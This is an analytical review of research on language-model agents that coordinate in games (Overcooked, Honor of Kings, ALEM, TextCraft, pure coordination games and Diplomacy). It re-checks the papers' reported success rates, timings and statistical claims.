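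In the cooking game Overcooked, SyncPlan completed its task in 88% to 100% of games, more than any other system with a language model. However, a policy trained without a language model did about as well and ran much faster. In Honor of Kings, a battle game between teams of five, SyncPlan succeeded in 86.3% of its tasks. Most of its lead there came from extra training for the model rather than from its planning method.

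### Two games that don't wait

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tests teamwork in a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of it. The kitchens make this hard. In a cramped one, the cooks keep getting in each other's way, and in another, neither can serve a soup alone.

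Honor of Kings is a mobile game published by Tencent. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by breaking through the enemy's defensive towers and destroying the crystal in its base, usually within 15 to 20 minutes. SyncPlan has the much smaller task of directing up to five heroes to kill one named enemy hero.

Delay is a problem here, as in StarCraft. Plans can also become outdated, as when an ambush meant for a lone enemy fails because another hero turns up. Even when the plan still fits, teammates can mistime their actions. A person understands "attack after your teammate arrives", but a simple program can't check a condition written as a sentence, so one hero may attack too early and die. The Codex agents in Brood War lost soldiers in much the same way.

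Calling the model more often keeps the plan up to date but adds delay. Earlier systems for Overcooked handled this conflict in different ways.

### From three layers to one planner

*LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two language models and a script. The slow model, GPT-3.5, works out what a human partner wants and chats with them. The fast model, a compressed Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, picks the next job, such as chopping lettuce, and the script makes the moves. If a partner asks for two chopped onions and then says "one more", the slow model has to infer that this means another onion, but the fast model can already act on the partner's original words in the meantime.

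The full system took an average of 1.07 seconds to pick a job after a command, compared with 4.16 seconds without the fast model. In games with 60 volunteers, the full system averaged 116 points across four kitchens, compared with 81 without the slow model and 69 without the fast model. The researchers left the version without a script out of these games because it often got stuck and couldn't reliably pick things up.

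*ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gave one cook a planner that predicts what its partner will do before choosing its own next job. The planner calls the language model again for every job and corrects its notes if the partner did something else. In the cramped kitchen, ProAgent scored 204 points with a written analysis and a prediction, 184 without the prediction and 100 with neither. The analysis seems to have helped more than the prediction, at least in that kitchen.

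DPT-Agent, introduced in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), separates thinking from acting more completely. A finite-state machine, a set of hand-written rules for switching between jobs, keeps the cook working at four steps a second. In the background, the language model writes guesses about the partner and lessons from the game so far, then turns them into code that changes the rules.

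In games with 68 people, DPT-Agent averaged 112 points in one kitchen and 161 in the other. Two common agent designs, given the same language model and a state machine, averaged 98 to 99 in the first kitchen and 115 to 120 in the second. The state machine's hand-written rules probably account for much of all these scores. The DPT-Agent paper acknowledges that it is hard to beat the plain state machine consistently across different language models.

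Each of these systems controls one cook and has to adapt to a partner. SyncPlan controls both cooks, so it doesn't have to infer a partner's intentions. The cooks also don't need to exchange messages, unlike the teammates in the survival game ALEM.

### Two cooks and one plan

SyncPlan's language model receives the game state and the team's task, and writes a chain of actions for each player. In Overcooked, the actions are moving to a place, facing a direction and interacting with an object. In Honor of Kings, they are killing a target, moving, attacking a tower, clearing the enemy's minor troops and returning to base. The program runs all the chains at the same time, so one player can be on its second action while another is on its fifth.

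The model can also include instructions for a player to wait until a teammate has started or finished a particular step, or until an object reaches a certain state, such as a pot with finished soup or an enemy whose health has fallen below a set level. It can join two conditions with "and" or "or". Because the instructions have a fixed format, the program can check them at every step without calling the model.

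Suppose there are already two onions in the pot. A simplified plan might look like this:

| Step | Cook A | Cook B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put a third onion in the pot | Fetch a plate |
| 2 | Move away from the pot | Wait until the soup is ready |
| 3 | – | Put the soup on the plate |
| 4 | – | Deliver the soup |

Cook B probably reaches the pot long before the soup is ready. The program makes B stand still while A continues with its own chain. When the pot's state changes to ready, B moves on to step 3. The model doesn't have to do anything during the 20 time steps the soup takes to cook.

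Waiting can also cause a deadlock, in which neither cook ever moves. This happens if the cooks meet at a gap wide enough for only one, and a bad plan makes each cook wait for the other to go through. To catch this, the program keeps a graph of who is waiting for whom. When A starts waiting for B, the program draws an arrow from A to B. Before it draws an arrow from B to A, it checks whether existing arrows already lead from A to B. Here they do, so the new arrow would complete a cycle, and the program prompts the model for a new plan. The new plan might send B through first and make only A wait.

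The same check finds longer cycles among five heroes, such as A waiting for B, B for C, and C for A. But if B is waiting for soup and nobody has added the third onion, B may wait forever without a cycle in the graph, so another method is needed to detect that kind of failure.

### Detecting a stale plan

That is partly the job of the plan staleness detector, a neural network with about 745,000 parameters, roughly one ten-thousandth the size of SyncPlan's own trained language model. At every step, it receives a list of the objects and players that matter to the rest of the plan, their current states, and how those states have changed over the last three steps. It combines these into a probability that the team needs a new plan:

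$$P_{\text{replan}} = \sigma\left(\text{MLP}(H_C^\top H_X)\right)$$

Here $H_C$ summarises which objects the remaining actions involve, and $H_X$ summarises what is happening to those objects. Multiplying the two gives more weight to changes that affect the plan. MLP is a small stack of neural network layers, and $\sigma$ turns its output into a number between 0 and 1. If that number is above 0.7, the program calls the language model.

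For example, if cook B drops the plate while waiting, B's next action no longer makes sense. The detector should respond to the change in what B is holding, and the new plan should have B pick up the plate. In one Honor of Kings game, the plan sent a support hero around the side of an enemy. Another enemy arrived unexpectedly and the hero's health dropped. The detector triggered a new plan in which the hero retreated and healed teammates while the others changed the timing of their attack.

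In validation, the detector caught 99% of the moments labelled as stale, and 73% of its alarms were correct. A false alarm triggers an extra call, which is usually less harmful than following a useless plan. However, the researchers trained the Overcooked detector on the same types of accident used in the tests, so it may be less accurate on problems it hasn't seen, such as a teammate who is too slow.

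In one Overcooked kitchen with accidents, removing the detector lowered the success rate from 94.1% to 82.3%. Those percentages and their error margins fit 17 games per version, which would mean 16 successes against 14, so this result is weak by itself. But without the detector, a less-trained version of SyncPlan also lost about 7 points, apparently over 97 games, and the full version lost 15 points in Honor of Kings. Together, these results make it fairly likely that the detector helps.

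The researchers also replaced the detector with a timer that called the model at short, regular intervals. In the same kitchen without accidents, success fell from 96.0% to 29.4% with one timer and 17.6% with a faster one. *SyncPlan* attributes this to new plans interrupting half-finished ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the timers lowered success by only 4 to 9 points for a model without the extra training. Perhaps the training made the model worse at taking over in the middle of a job.

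### Training the planner

SyncPlan can use an ordinary language model, but its best results come from Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model that the researchers trained further in two stages. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example plans, which came from Google's Gemini for Overcooked and from records of real matches for Honor of Kings.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote ten plans for the same situation, the program tried them in the game, and training made the plans with higher rewards more likely. The reward was

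$$R = 0.15f + 0.15e + 0.25\ell + 0.45s - p.$$

Here $f$ is the share of actions completed, $s$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, and $\ell$ is highest when the written plan has between 100 and 500 tokens. For a successful plan, $e$ is the share of the time limit left over; otherwise it is 0. The penalty $p$ is 1 for a deadlock, 0.3 for an order that makes no sense in the game, and up to 0.1 for an order in the wrong format.

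A plan of suitable length that delivers the soup after 40 of the 100 steps allowed earns 0.15 + 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.94 if the cooks complete every action. A plan that is three-quarters complete when time runs out earns about 0.36, but one that gets equally far and then deadlocks receives about −0.64. The model therefore has a strong incentive to avoid plans in which players wait for each other.

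Reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 76.9% to 88.3% in the hardest Overcooked setting and from 79.0% to 86.3% in Honor of Kings. The training games had no scripted accidents, so the gain probably came from better timing and fewer collisions.

The researchers didn't test SyncPlan without the wait instructions it is named for, so it is unclear how much those instructions contribute to its success.

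### Checking the Overcooked results

The tests used three kitchens, called Coordination, Ring and Symmetric, and the task was to make and deliver one soup. The researchers ran Coordination both normally and with accidents, and the other two only with accidents. In an accident, a cook drops something, an onion falls out of the pot, or the game moves a cook to a distant counter.

The table includes two other language-model systems. A-ToM reasons about what a partner is thinking, and Collab comes from a benchmark for cooperating models. The table shows the more successful of A-ToM's two versions.

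| System | Coordination | Coordination with accidents | Ring with accidents | Symmetric with accidents | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyncPlan | 96.1% | 93.0% | 88.3% | 100% | 4–9 seconds |
| SyncPlan without extra training | 92.2% | 88.4% | 76.5% | 100% | 11–25 seconds |
| DPT-Agent | 91.3% | 71.5% | 69.3% | 96.3% | 38–69 minutes |
| ProAgent | 88.0% | 65.0% | 59.0% | 94.0% | 13–23 minutes |
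| A-ToM | 86.0% | 62.3% | 76.0% | 94.3% | 4–7 hours |
| Collab | 79.5% | 63.0% | 50.7% | 95.9% | 5–6 hours |
| PBT (no language model) | 92.0% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 98.1% | Under 0.3 seconds |

*SyncPlan* claims an average gain of 12.2 percentage points over the strongest language-model baseline in each setting. That figure is actually the average gap to DPT-Agent. In the ring kitchen, A-ToM did better than DPT-Agent, so SyncPlan's lead over the strongest baseline there is 12.3 points, not 19.0. With this correction, the average gain is

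$$\frac{4.8 + 21.5 + 12.3 + 3.7}{4} \approx 10.6.$$

This is still a large improvement, but most of it comes from two of the four settings. Even without extra training, SyncPlan was well ahead of DPT-Agent in the Coordination kitchen with accidents, so its planning method does seem to help when something goes wrong.

The claim that SyncPlan needs less than 0.05% of the running time of existing language-model systems is even less accurate. It is true for A-ToM and Collab, which took hours, but SyncPlan needed 0.10% to 0.35% of DPT-Agent's running time and 0.5% to 0.6% of ProAgent's. It was still at least 150 times faster than either of those two.

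DPT-Agent's time is also strange. The system is designed to keep acting while the model thinks. At its designers' speed of four steps a second, the average undisturbed game of 67 steps would last about 17 seconds, but *SyncPlan* lists 38 minutes. *SyncPlan* may have paused the game for each of the model's replies, which would remove the main advantage of DPT-Agent's design. The table is therefore poor evidence of how the two systems would compare in a live game.

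### A trained policy does about as well

Population-based training (PBT) uses no language model. It keeps a group of policies that learn by playing in pairs, and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best that have slightly different training settings. In the ring kitchen, PBT succeeded in 96.2% of games, compared with 91.0% for FCP, another trained policy, and 88.3% for SyncPlan. SyncPlan was ahead of PBT in the other three settings, but by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Averaged over all four, SyncPlan succeeded in 94.4% of games and PBT in 93.8%, and PBT ran about 20 to 34 times faster.

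PBT's results with accidents are consistent with 53 games per kitchen. If SyncPlan played about the same number, even the 8-point gap in the ring kitchen could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12), as could SyncPlan's own small leads elsewhere. *SyncPlan* reports significance tests only against the other language-model systems, not against PBT.

These games have no human players, so they don't expose a known weakness of PBT. Carroll and colleagues found that policies trained with each other did very well together but much worse with a model of human play. An opponent's mistake usually helps in a zero-sum game, but in a team game, a policy that relies on its partner to fetch the plate may stand by the pot while the partner goes for another onion. Their tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. SyncPlan has not been shown to work with people either, because it controls every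 cook.

Trained policies can also have trouble in a new kitchen. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested several methods in 100 kitchens not used in training. FCP and four other methods that train in a single kitchen failed there. PBT wasn't among them, but it may well have the same problem if it trains in only one kitchen. A policy trained with varied partners in many kitchens did much better, so a language model isn't the only solution.

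SyncPlan's untrained version might have its biggest advantage in an unfamiliar kitchen, because it can start zero-shot from a description of the layout. The researchers tested only three layouts, so they haven't shown this.

### Killing one hero in Honor of Kings

Honor of Kings has more players than Overcooked, and enemies who fight back. The researchers added no accidents because the enemy heroes and any teammates outside SyncPlan's control already change the situation. The time ratio in the table is apparently computing time divided by game time, so a system needs a ratio below about 1 to keep up with a live match.

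| System | Language model | Success rate | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.3% | 15.34 |
| DPT-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 68.7% | 21.76 |
| SyncPlan without extra training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.1% | 7.32 |
| ProAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5% | 19.29 |
| DPT-Agent | DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4% | 23.10 |
| SyncPlan without extra training | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.4% | 9.41 |
| SyncPlan after imitation | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.0% | 0.96 |
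| SyncPlan after both stages | Qwen2.5-7B | 86.3% | 0.83 |

SyncPlan's headline result is a 17.6-point lead over DPT-Agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash. DPT-Agent did better on DeepSeek-R1, which cuts the lead to 14.9 points. When both used the same language model, SyncPlan led by only 3.4 points with Gemini and 3.0 with DeepSeek, and both differences are smaller than the margins of error. The other 12 to 14 points came when SyncPlan switched to a smaller model trained for this game. DPT-Agent had no such training, and nobody knows how much it would have gained.

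The small model also explains most of the speed-up. With it, SyncPlan ran 26 times faster than DPT-Agent with Gemini. When both used Gemini, SyncPlan was only about 3 times faster, so the small model accounts for the remaining factor of nearly 9. Without it, SyncPlan would have been far too slow for a live match, so in this game training the model matters at least as much as the planning method.

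A success means the team killed the named enemy in time. This measure suits the game's Commander Mode, in which, according to Tencent Cloud, a player commands AI teammates. The player chooses the target, and the system has to carry out the order. The training examples also came from this mode.

But a team could kill a hero and still lose the match. The task would count as a success even if the team lost two of its own heroes in the attack, or left a tower undefended while all five chased one enemy. SyncPlan also doesn't have to decide whether the enemy is worth chasing, which is a large part of strategy in this kind of game. Even for the task itself, the success rate is hard to judge because the researchers didn't measure how often the game's built-in teammates kill the same enemy without a coordinator.

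*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained an earlier system to play full matches of Honor of Kings without a language model. The system won 40 of 42 matches against professionals and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against top-ranked players. It also chose heroes before a match by searching through possible line-ups, as *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) describes.

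*SyncPlan* has no trained policy as a baseline in Honor of Kings, on the grounds that one would need its own training process and carefully designed rewards. That is a fair practical reason, and a policy trained to win matches wouldn't necessarily follow a player's order to attack a particular hero. A useful next test would compare how often a team wins whole matches when SyncPlan directs it with how often the built-in teammates win the same matches without SyncPlan.

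## Teammates coordinating by message in a survival world

In the survival game ALEM, three language models control one character each and have to agree on what to do by sending messages, whereas in SyncPlan one model plans for both cooks. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on the game in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*. On the hardest setting, the models earned an average of 6.2% of the available reward. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, coordinated about as well as policies trained for a billion steps, but its coordination score fell by more than two-thirds without messages.

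Messaging doesn't help every team, though. In a strategy game, two stronger models lost most of their matches when they could chat, largely because they kept agreeing on a bad plan.

### Three ways to depend on a teammate

ALEM builds on Craftax, a two-dimensional game in which players gather wood and stone, make tools, find food and water, fight monsters and climb down through nine levels. The three characters are a warrior, a forager and a miner. A game lasts up to 10,000 steps and ends early if all three die.

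At every step, the harness gives each model the rules, a description of its surroundings, its teammates' positions and health, and its own last eight observations and actions. The model returns one action. It can also send both teammates a message of up to 400 characters and write up to 1,000 characters of private notes, which are its only long-term memory. The game waits for all three replies, so models aren't penalized for thinking slowly.

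The players depend on each other in three ways, which differ in how much time can pass between their actions. In a long-range dependence, one player gathers wood for a pickaxe, and another uses the pickaxe much later to mine stone. In a handover, one player starts mining a block or building a shelter, and a different player has to finish within a few steps. In a same-moment action, for example, three players may have to stand on different sides of a tree, face it and act in the same step.

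Some tasks designed for simultaneous action reward players only if enough of them take part, while others let one player try alone but give a bonus for acting together. The game assigns these requirements at random in each new world, so a team can't rely on a memorised routine.

Roles work through what Tessera and colleagues call soft specialisation. Any character can attempt any job, but only the specialist always succeeds. Anyone else succeeds with probability

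$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the difficulty: 0.3 on Easy, 0.6 on Medium and 0.9 on Hard. Making a pickaxe is the miner's job. A warrior who tries it needs about 1.4 attempts on average on Easy and 10 on Hard, so on Hard it usually makes sense to ask the miner. In one Hard game, Gemini's warrior planned to make a pickaxe itself and to keep trying if it failed. Its notes put the chance of failure at about 40%, when it was really 90%. The prompt lists the success rates for all three difficulties but doesn't state which one applies.

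With a higher $\alpha$, more tasks also need all three players, and the time for a handover falls from 9–17 steps on Easy to 3–6 on Hard. The map and the number of joint tasks stay the same, so the three settings are easy to compare.

### Good players, poor teammates

The game has 93 achievements, 27 of them for coordination. Each one counts once per game, whichever player unlocks it. Base achievements, such as collecting coal or defeating a zombie, are worth up to 217 points, and coordination achievements up to 159. Tessera and colleagues report each score as a percentage of its own maximum, so the total is a weighted average:

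$$\text{Total} = \frac{217 \times \text{Base} + 159 \times \text{Coordination}}{376}$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 13.8% on base tasks and 17.5% on coordination, for a combined score of 15.4%. In all but the last three rows of the table, each team is three copies of the same model.

| Hard setting | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
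| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% | 7.4% |
| Average of 13 models | 5.6% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Policies trained for 1 billion steps | 13.6% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Script that sees the whole game | 7.3% | 17.0% | 11.4% |
| Three people, one session | 24.4% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

Gemini's coordination score only roughly matches that of the trained policies, since its 95% interval runs from 13.5% to 21.5% over ten games. The two also succeed at different things. Gemini earned 7% of the reward for joint construction, which requires a long chain of preparation, while the trained policies earned none. On Easy, the policies had the higher total, 21.4% to 18.1%.

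GPT-5.4 ranked second among the models on base tasks but below average on coordination. Gemma 4 26B coordinated better, even though the harness could read a valid action from only 62% of its replies. GPT-5.4 traded with its teammates more than any other model did, but handing over wood works at any distance and needs no timing, whereas chopping a tree together requires agents to be in the same place at the same time. Tessera and colleagues didn't analyse GPT-5.4's messages, so the cause of its low coordination score is unclear.

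The language models' average total was nearly the same on Easy (6.1%) and Hard (6.2%), while the trained policies fell from 21.4% to 15.3%. Most of the language models probably coordinated too rarely for the stricter requirements to matter.

Much of the coordination also depended on the harness. Gemma 4 31B scored 0.7% on coordination when it was given only the rules of the survival game, and 8.8% when the harness also explained joint actions and showed during play how many players each target needed. With this help, its score on base tasks fell from 10.1% to 7.3%, perhaps because joint tasks took up time. It scored highest on base tasks, at 12.8%, when it played alone without roles or joint tasks.

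The people in the last row were three of the researchers, who shared a keyboard, talked freely and saw the same information as the models. They stopped after two hours and 455 steps with all three characters alive. They earned more than Gemini, mostly on base tasks, in less than half the steps, since Gemini's games averaged about 1,100. One session by people who built the game is weak evidence about human players in general, but it shows that much higher scores than the models' are possible, especially since the team had used less than 5% of the allowed steps.

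The models in these tests date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may coordinate much better.

### What the messages do

Tessera and colleagues removed one part of the harness at a time for two models on Hard. They turned reasoning off for Gemma 4 31B and set it to the lowest level for Gemini, where it can't be turned off.

| | Gemini: coordination | Gemini: base | Gemma: coordination | Gemma: base |
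|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 17.5% | 13.8% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| No messages | 5.3% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| No private notes | 13.1% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Little or no reasoning | 9.7% | 10.3% | 5.5% | 4.6% |

Removing messages had the largest effect on coordination for both models, while base scores changed by only a point or two. Gemini without messages coordinated about as poorly as GPT-5.4 did with them. Players still coordinated somewhat without messages, probably because each could see where its teammates were and which tasks needed help.

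Early in one game, a Gemini player proposed a tree that needed three players, gave each of them a side to stand on, and suggested acting together once everyone was ready. To find out how typical such messages are, Tessera and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, label a sample of 2,375 messages from all three difficulties:

| Share of messages that | Gemini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Propose or refer to a joint target | 39.1% | 30.6% |
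| Ask a particular teammate to do something | 41.1% | 31.1% |
| Coordinate timing | 35.7% | 21.7% |

The timing gap is the most likely to matter, because an action that players must take at the same moment fails if one of them is a step late. It is also the only one of the three gaps that remains clear when only Hard is considered. Both models mostly announced plans and gave instructions, and fewer than 2% of their messages contained a question.

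These counts don't prove that better messages about timing caused Gemini's higher score, since the two models differ in many other ways. The labelling model is also from the same family as Gemini, and nobody compared its labels with human ones.

A second experiment supports the main result. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of 3 to 20 characters tasks that no single character could complete, such as mining ore, smelting it and forging a sword. Teams using Gemini 3 Flash completed 52.0% of the tasks with chat and 22.9% without it. A single model that held all the roles and items completed 28.6%.

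Giving the silent teams a plan written by people didn't make up for the lack of chat. They completed 17.6% of tasks with the plan and 22.9% without it. These percentages fit samples of about 35 tasks, so the difference is roughly two tasks and may be chance. Shu and colleagues suggest that a player following a fixed plan gets stuck when a teammate's part goes wrong, since it can't ask what happened or propose a change.

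Sending more messages didn't lead to better results either. GPT-5 Mini sent 44 messages per task and completed 36.0% of tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash sent 11 messages per task. In this game, unlike in ALEM, sending a message uses up a turn, and GPT-5 Mini spent 26% of its actions chatting on the tasks it failed.

### Agreeing on a bad plan

In *TextCraft*, Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a case in which chat made strong models worse. Their TextCraft is a text-based war game, unrelated to the crafting environment of the same name in which Park and Kwon tested Multi². Each model controls all of its own workers and soldiers. In the two-against-two version, allies have separate armies and can't see what the other sees. The researchers let one team chat and had it play against a team of the same two models that couldn't chat.

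| Models on both teams | Chatting team won | Silent team won | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 | 18 | 0 |

The lead in the middle row could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.21), but the deficit in the last row probably isn't (p ≈ 0.02).

Haiku and DeepSeek, the weakest pair, often passed on false information. Haiku's reports that its barracks was ready were wrong in 21 of 25 checked messages, and DeepSeek held back its army to wait for soldiers who didn't exist. Astra and Fable made no such mistakes in 33 checked reports. Their problem was that in 15 of 24 games they agreed to save up for extra command centres, the main buildings of a base, while the silent team built soldiers and attacked. They finished only one of those command centres in all 24 games.

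On one map, Astra and Fable agreed on an extra command centre in all eight games and lost every time. Artiles and colleagues replayed three of the games, changing only 16 chat messages. Whenever one ally proposed the extra command centre, they edited the other's reply into an objection. The chatting team won all three replays. It also used the chat well, with both allies firing at the same target in 30% of their kills, compared with 4% for the silent team.

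The edit removed an agreement but also gave the players correct strategic advice, so replacing the reply with a neutral one might test the agreement more fairly. Still, the replays are good evidence that the plan made in the chat caused the losses. Messages normally arrived one step late, which seems to have contributed too. When the allies could exchange messages before choosing their orders, they won five of eight games on that map.

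The difference from ALEM probably comes from how much a player can achieve alone. In ALEM, a tree that needs three players is worthless to a player without partners, so almost any agreement is better than none. In TextCraft, each ally can build an army and attack without asking anyone, and the enemy benefits from every step the allies spend on a slow plan.

### Notes for planning and notes for status

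Removing the private notes lowered Gemini's coordination from 17.5% to 13.1% but hardly affected Gemma's. Gemini's drop is uncertain because each version was tested in just ten games. If the drop is real, the content of the notes could plausibly explain it.

Gemini often used its notes as a schedule. In one game, the warrior planned to complete a handover on step 9, move west on step 10 and give wood to the forager on step 11, because it expected the forager to ask for wood on step 10. Gemma mostly wrote a single line about the present, such as its position, an obstacle it had just hit and a sleeping teammate. Much of that information appears in the next observation, so losing it does little harm.

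In the labelled sample, 68.7% of Gemini's notes contained an ordered plan, compared with 32.5% of Gemma's. Contingency plans, such as what to do if a teammate doesn't arrive, appeared in 17.9% of Gemini's notes and 3.5% of Gemma's. Neither model used the notes much to record lessons from earlier in the game, although both could see their last eight actions without notes. Words that refer to the past, such as "tried" or "failed", appeared in fewer than one in ten entries.

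The models also planned in their reasoning texts, Gemma in 66.3% of them and Gemini in 83.6%. A plan that appears only in the reasoning disappears after that step, and teammates never see it. When Gemini's reasoning contained a plan, its notes or message for that step also contained one 88.8% of the time, compared with 60.3% for Gemma.

Reducing the reasoning lowered both scores for both models, so reasoning affects general play as well as teamwork. It also changed their messages and notes. Gemini's average message shrank from 132 characters to 53, and its step-by-step schedules almost vanished from the notes. Some of its loss in coordination may therefore come from poorer messages. Gemma wrote longer notes, in which it worked through routes and corrected itself. In one entry it recorded that it had tried to walk west five times without moving and concluded that a construction site was in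 the way. The longer notes didn't make up for the reduced reasoning, since Gemma's coordination still fell from 8.8% to 5.5%.

### Teams of different models

Tessera and colleagues also tested six mixed-model teams on Hard. They compared each team's scores with the average scores of its three models when each played with copies of itself. Coordination was lower in all six teams, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Base scores were higher in five of the six, with an average gain of 1.1 points.

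One possible reason is that different models plan and communicate differently. A schedule like the warrior's works only if the forager asks for wood on step 10, and a partner that plans one step at a time may be doing something else by then. Copies of one model are more likely to word and interpret a request in the same way.

But this pattern could also arise without any misunderstanding, because of how the two kinds of task work. A base achievement counts if any one player manages it, so one strong player can carry the team. A joint task can fail if any one player is late. Suppose a strong model does its part in time with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.5, independently of each other. A team with one strong and two weak players would compare with the average of the matching teams of copies as follows:

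| Chance of success | Mixed team | Average of teams of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Joint task that needs all three | 22.5% | 32.6% |
| Base task that needs any one | 97.5% | 91.6% |

The mixed team is worse at the joint task and better at the base task, just as in ALEM. If weak links were the whole explanation, however, a mixed team should still coordinate at least as well as three copies of its weakest member. The published scores allow a rough check:

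| Mixed team | Its coordination | Average for teams of copies | Lowest of those teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, 26B and 31B | 5.9% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| Gemini, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | 7.3% | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Gemini, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 27B | 7.4% | 9.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B | 3.7% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemini as warrior, Gemma 4 26B and 31B | 5.0% | 11.9% | 8.8% |
| Gemini as miner, Gemma 4 26B and 31B | 8.6% | 11.9% | 8.8% |

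Only the team with Gemini as warrior scored clearly below its weakest member, so the weakest member's ability could explain most of the results. That team improved from 5.0% to 8.6% when the same three models swapped roles and Gemini became the miner. A capable miner may matter more because pickaxes unlock so many later tasks, but all three models changed roles at once, and most teams played only ten games.

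Researchers could help separate the two explanations by counting how often players carry out a teammate's request in mixed teams and in teams of copies of the same model. If Gemma follows requests from Gemma more reliably than requests from Gemini, different habits are probably part of the problem.

### Copies that can't communicate

Even without messages, players in ALEM can watch each other for hundreds of steps. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies games where players can neither send messages nor watch each other. Copies of one model choose their actions once, at the same time, knowing only that the other players run the same model.

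In one of their examples, two copies both choose action A and receive 3 and 2 points. These payoffs, with Player 1's points first, produce the numbers in that example:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both players want to match, but Player 1 would rather match on A and Player 2 on B. Matching on either action is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching alone. It is hard for the players to settle on the same one without talking.

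There is also an equilibrium in which both players choose at random. Player 1 picks A with probability 3/5, and Player 2 picks A with probability 2/5. Player 1 then expects 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 points from A and 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 from B, and so can't do better by changing. The same holds for Player 2. Together they expect 2.4 points, which is the Nash benchmark for this game. In general, Sinishaw and colleagues use the symmetric equilibrium with the lowest combined payoff. They score a result as

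$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a-N}{O-N} & \text{if } a \ge N \\[2ex] \dfrac{a-N}{N-W} & \text{if } a < N \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the combined payoff the players achieve, $N$ the benchmark, $O$ the best possible combined payoff and $W$ the worst. Here $N = 2.4$, $O = 5$ and $W = 0$. If both players choose A, they earn 5 points and score (5 − 2.4)/(5 − 2.4) = 1. If each picks its own favourite, they fail to match and score (0 − 2.4)/(2.4 − 0) = −1. If each tosses a fair coin, they match half the time, earn 2.5 points on average and score about 0.04.

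In this example, if two copies reason identically and each chooses its own favourite, they get the worst result. They need a rule that treats them differently, such as both choosing Player 1's favourite.

In pairs, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the benchmark in nearly all the games, and Gemini reached the best possible result in five of the seven kinds. The 11 smaller open models did moderately well when the players had to match, but several scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions. Having more actions to choose from, up to ten, made little difference.

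A model can sometimes beat this benchmark without reasoning about a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the benchmark is mutual betrayal, so a model that tends to cooperate scores well. A comparison run in which the models are told their partner is a different model would show how much the shared identity matters.

Sinishaw and colleagues ran the team games, which had two teams of two or three players each, only with the open models. When players had two actions, most models fell below the benchmark in several kinds of game. When they had three, nearly all the models fell below it in nearly every kind. Only Gemma 4 E4B and DeepSeek-R1 14B stayed clearly above it in any kind, and they did so in games where each team needed a set number of players to take part.

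A model with a single partner has to predict one choice, whereas a model in a team of three has to guess how its teammates will divide among the available actions. The number of possible divisions grows with the number of actions. That may explain the decline, but the team games also had different rules and payoffs from the games for pairs. The two strongest models played only in pairs because team games would have cost too much, so their results may not carry over to teams of three like those in ALEM.

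## Negotiation and planning in Diplomacy

The teammates in ALEM shared one score, so none of them gained by lying. In Diplomacy, seven players need each other's help but only one can win outright, so any promise may be a lie. Meta's Cicero, the best-known AI Diplomacy player, reversed the usual division of labour by using a search algorithm to choose its moves and a language model to write its messages.

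*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, 2022) reported that the AI agent Cicero scored about twice as much as the people it played. Later tests suggest that its planning contributed more to this result than its messages did. General language models can now play the whole game without a separate planner, but nobody has shown that they play as well as Cicero did.

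### Promises that bind nobody

The board is a map of Europe with 75 regions, of which 34 are supply centres. Each centre lets its owner keep one army or fleet. The players lead Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey, and anyone who gains 18 centres wins.

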